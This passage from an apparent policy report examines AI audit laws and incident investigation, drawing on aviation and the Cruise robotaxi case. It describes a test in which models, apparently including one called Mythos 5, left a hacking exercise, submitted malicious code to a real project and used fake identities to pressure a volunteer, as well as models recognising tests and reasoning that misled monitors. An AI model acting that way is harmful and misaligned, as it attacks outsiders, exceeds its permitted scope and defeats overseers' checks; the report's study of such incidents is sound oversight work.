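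Amazon and Kairos are the more interesting cases for the anticipatory effect because they had about six months after the first results to realise they might be tested next, yet their systems still made many errors. Companies seem to have been most eager to avoid bad publicity after they had already received some. If so, a public test may lead companies to fix the systems it covers but do little to improve the rest of the industry, unless other companies expect to be tested too.

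### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois will require audits of the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Advocates sought the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed that framework and met the Act's related duties, which include publishing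 safety information about new models.

The Act fixes the worst flaw of Local Law 144 because its coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which can be measured, whereas New York's test depends on how much an employer relies on a score. From January 2027, covered developers must also file a statement with the state and renew it each year. Officials will therefore have a list of who must be audited, and a missing report will count as evidence of a violation. A developer could still stay below the threshold by reaching the same abilities with less computing power.

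The Act also places the duty on the company that has the evidence. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, so it should not have to ask a third party for data as New York's auditors did. But the developer can make the auditor work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The rules on independence are less complete. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not specify whether an auditor may also sell the developer advice. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed were divided on that question, which Europe's law addresses directly.

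Illinois, like New York before it, sets no minimum standard for results. The Act requires a developer's framework to describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, but does not say what those thresholds should be. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own commitments. A company that promises 30 specific tests and skips two would have deviations to explain, but an auditor would struggle to find any deviation from a promise to "assess risks as appropriate." Expecting an audit therefore gives developers some reason to make vaguer promises. Developers must also publish the framework and justify any important change within 30 days, which encourages more specific promises if customers and critics read it.

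The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The audit can demonstrate this, but a developer might follow every step of a procedure that fails to detect the danger. The Act requires the auditor to assess internal controls and explain its methods, but not to run its own tests on a model, although such tests exposed the errors in facial analysis.

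A developer will find it harder than a New York employer to hide an unfavorable report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact material to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act allows the same redactions when state officials ask to see the report, so they may have to rely on the developer's description of the most important parts.

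The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can seek them. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, which removes one reason to fear a candid report, though a claimant could still try to use the report in a lawsuit under another law.

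New York's auditors began work without agreed standards. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Researchers can also use that time to save the frameworks that developers publish before the audits begin. If those frameworks contain fewer specific, checkable promises in 2028 than in 2026, developers probably made the change to leave auditors less to check.

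## Incident investigation and what it asks of AI developers

Unlike a scheduled audit, an incident investigation starts because something has gone wrong. Aviation has prepared for such investigations for decades by fitting airliners with recorders that capture flight data and cockpit sound, so evidence exists before anyone knows what investigators will ask. AI developers can go further by storing the system that made a decision and running it again.

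### Looking for causes instead of blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes preventing further accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation. A suit for damages usually depends on whether someone broke a legal duty, but an accident board can consider any cause that somebody could remove. If a tired pilot misreads a confusing display, the board can recommend a clearer display and shorter shifts, even if neither the manufacturer nor the airline broke the law.

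The United States keeps accident investigations partly separate from lawsuits. Claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report in a suit for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. The manufacturer and the airline may lend engineers to the investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. A company can therefore help find its own mistake without giving claimants an official finding to use against it.

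Accidents are rare, so aviation also depends on people reporting mistakes that hurt nobody. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that pilots and air traffic controllers could report in confidence and without punishment. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control service, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The number of such incidents is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so most of these extra reports probably concerned incidents that controllers would not have reported before. The same law also made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment may not explain the whole rise.

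Critics object that people take less care if they expect no punishment. Suppose controllers who fear punishment make 80 errors a year and report 8, while protected controllers make 100 and report 70. Protection makes flying safer only if the 62 extra reports help prevent more than 20 errors. The Danish figures count only reports, so they don't show whether protection reduces errors overall.

Aviation usually compromises by protecting honest mistakes but not deliberate wrongdoing. US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. This fits the evidence from Brazil, where fear of prosecution seems to have led mayors to steal less. Theft is deliberate, unlike a controller's misjudgement of a distance, so fear of punishment is more likely to deter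 it.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

US carmakers must report crashes but have little of aviation's protection. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered about 100 companies to report serious crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active in the 30 seconds before impact. The companies had one day to file a first report and ten days to update it. In 2025 the agency extended the first deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

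The first results, published in June 2022, covered 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them reported by Tesla. The agency warned against ranking companies by these totals because it did not know how many miles each system had driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so Tesla's better records made it look worse, as with the Chilean auctions.

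The reports have contributed to some design changes. In May 2024 the agency began investigating Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after 22 reports of collisions and unexpected driving, including several in which cars hit gates or chains. Waymo released improved software that November and formally recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. The timing is consistent with pressure from the investigation, but Waymo also had its own reasons to stop its cars from hitting gates. Nobody has compared similar developers with and without a duty to report.

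### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise staff played a video of the crash at the briefings but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists and its first written reports to the federal agency.

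California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. In November 2024 Cruise nevertheless admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay the highway safety agency $1.5 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

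In response to the crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 so that new software would keep them still after a similar collision. Its settlement with the agency mainly concerned reporting, and required a plan for complying with the crash-reporting order and more information about Cruise's operations. The prospect of having to report crashes had not prevented the fault or ensured a full account of it, but the company's recordings ensured that the omission was discovered.

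### What frontier developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies a similar duty to companies that train the most powerful AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's.

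SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

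Only the last category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. Much of what is known about aviation safety comes from near misses, but an AI developer could have many near misses without being required to report any to California.

The protection is also narrower than in aviation. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and protects certain safety employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers. New York's Act has no similar section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Neither Act gives a developer immunity for what it reports or stops claimants from using the report as evidence, whereas federal law bars them from using an accident board's findings. A company that expects a lawsuit may therefore report as little as the law allows.

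### A test that reached real people

An incident in July 2026 shows what a fuller investigation of an AI system can involve. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise inside a simulated network. It left the internet accessible and switched off the developers' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models acted outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, targeting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

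UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The institute's report, published a week later, lists several causes, as an accident board's would, and includes the institute's own decisions among them. Some instructions wrongly ruled out the only intended solution. The institute had not told the models to avoid using the internet against outsiders. No system monitored the runs in real time, and the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

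The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with these instructions. But in other runs, a model went outside the exercise even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

The institute and Anthropic disclosed the incident, although on a plain reading neither state law would have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the model had deceived a stranger rather than its developer.

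### Running the decision again

An accident board can't put a pilot back in the cockpit with no memory of the crash. After an airliner landed on the Hudson River in New York in 2009, investigators had other pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some reached a runway by turning back at once, but they knew what was coming. In the one run that included a 35-second delay for the crew to understand what had happened, the aircraft crashed. Such tests help correct for hindsight bias, but investigators can't use them to find out what the original pilot would have done if one warning had been different.

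Investigators can come closer with an AI model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute did this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary that the model continues from. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added facts to it, such as evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 steps. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the responses to the model's actions, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

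With about four facts added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and hurt a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 such facts. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%.

These results count against the simplest explanation, that the model attacked because it lacked evidence that its target was real. They also suggest that better information about the target would probably not have prevented the incident, while an explicit prohibition would have made it much less likely. Neither the original record nor an interview with the model could have established this. The model's answers to direct questions were a poor guide to its actions, and the same was true of five of the six other models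 the researchers tested this way.

Replay can also show that a good outcome was partly luck. In a separate assessment of four earlier incidents, Anthropic describes an unreleased research model that broke into outside systems during an exercise and stopped once it recognised that they were real. When researchers ran the model again from earlier points, it kept attacking in most cases. Someone who read only the original record might have wrongly concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

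A model may recognise the replay, a weakness the method shares with flight simulators. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the replay results for this reason. In a related set of simulated exercises, it stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. A model may attack more freely if it treats the scene as unreal, or behave better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

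### Two accounts of the same incident

Anthropic and the institute's researchers published separate analyses on the same day in October, and the basic facts match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations. The institute also counts a tenth run, which involved an OpenAI model. XenoSpectrum's comparison of the two analyses reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested and newer models much less aggressive.

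Anthropic suggested that improved training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, but the institute would not rule out that the models had simply recognised the test. In the institute's 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, a check on whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

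Anthropic has a commercial interest in the more flattering explanation, but it also has evidence that the institute lacks. In its assessment of the earlier incidents, Anthropic reports that adding certain training exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they did not know enough about the training to explain the change confidently. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need situations that the newer models do not recognise as tests, or records of how those models behave in ordinary work.

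Neither organisation was independent in the way an accident board is, because the institute had set up the exercise and Anthropic had built the model. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Both are working with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. For the four earlier incidents, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the incident period, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

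### What a developer has to keep

Like the benefits office repeating a decision, an investigator needs the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings for randomness. Replaying a long task takes more:

| What else to keep | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Any summaries made during the task | The investigator changes one fact here and leaves the rest alone |
| Every action and the response to it | A simulator needs the real responses to produce believable new ones |
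| Time limits and active safeguards | Different limits or safeguards can change the behaviour being investigated |
| The model's full written reasoning | A shortened version may leave out the step that matters |

The written reasoning needs the most caution, because it can mislead a reviewer more easily than a record of actions and responses can. In July, Anthropic attributed its first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, after replaying the incidents, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. The company also found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious of these incidents, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

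The July account also suggests that fast reporting has limits. A developer can usually establish what happened within New York's 72-hour deadline, but may need months to find the cause. An early report is more useful if the developer can correct its explanation later without being treated as dishonest, provided it discloses the known facts at the start, which Cruise did not do.

Developers also have to keep records long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out some that it should have included. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, would probably have lost the evidence. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

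The benefits office could use replay to test its own instructions as well as the facts of a claim. Suppose its language model recommends refusing a claim in 60 of 100 replays. If the office deletes an instruction to "watch for exaggerated symptoms" and the model then recommends refusal in only 20 of 100, the instruction was an important cause of the refusal recommendations.

### Changes since the incident

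Both organisations changed how they test models. UK AISI said it would require staff to justify internet access, monitor exercises as they run and check that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testers to isolate exercises from the internet by default and to state limits as instructions instead of descriptions. For example, "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access", which had been false in Anthropic's incidents. The institute's replays later gave some support to this advice, since the prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than the added facts did.

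Most of these measures change the environment a model works in. Anthropic has also added tests before release, including an exercise with no permitted solution, and these could affect the design of later models. But all of these measures followed an incident, so they are little evidence of whether developers build differently because they expect an investigation. Anthropic came closest to acting in anticipation when it began searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed an incident. Once one company has searched its records and published what it found, a competitor may not want outsiders to find its incidents first.

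Developers can also avoid investigators. The institute tests unreleased models by agreement and has no legal power to demand them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute did not test a later model before its release. A developer could have reasons for this other than avoiding scrutiny, but an airline could not refuse an investigation after a crash.

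The new laws are too recent to provide much evidence. California is due to start publishing anonymous yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027. These will give researchers a count of reports, but the count could rise because models became more dangerous or because companies became more candid. To study design, researchers would need to know what developers logged and tested before an incident, and whether that changed when the reporting duties began. Comparing companies before and after New York's law takes effect will not clearly show the effect of reporting duties, because California's law already covers most of the same companies.
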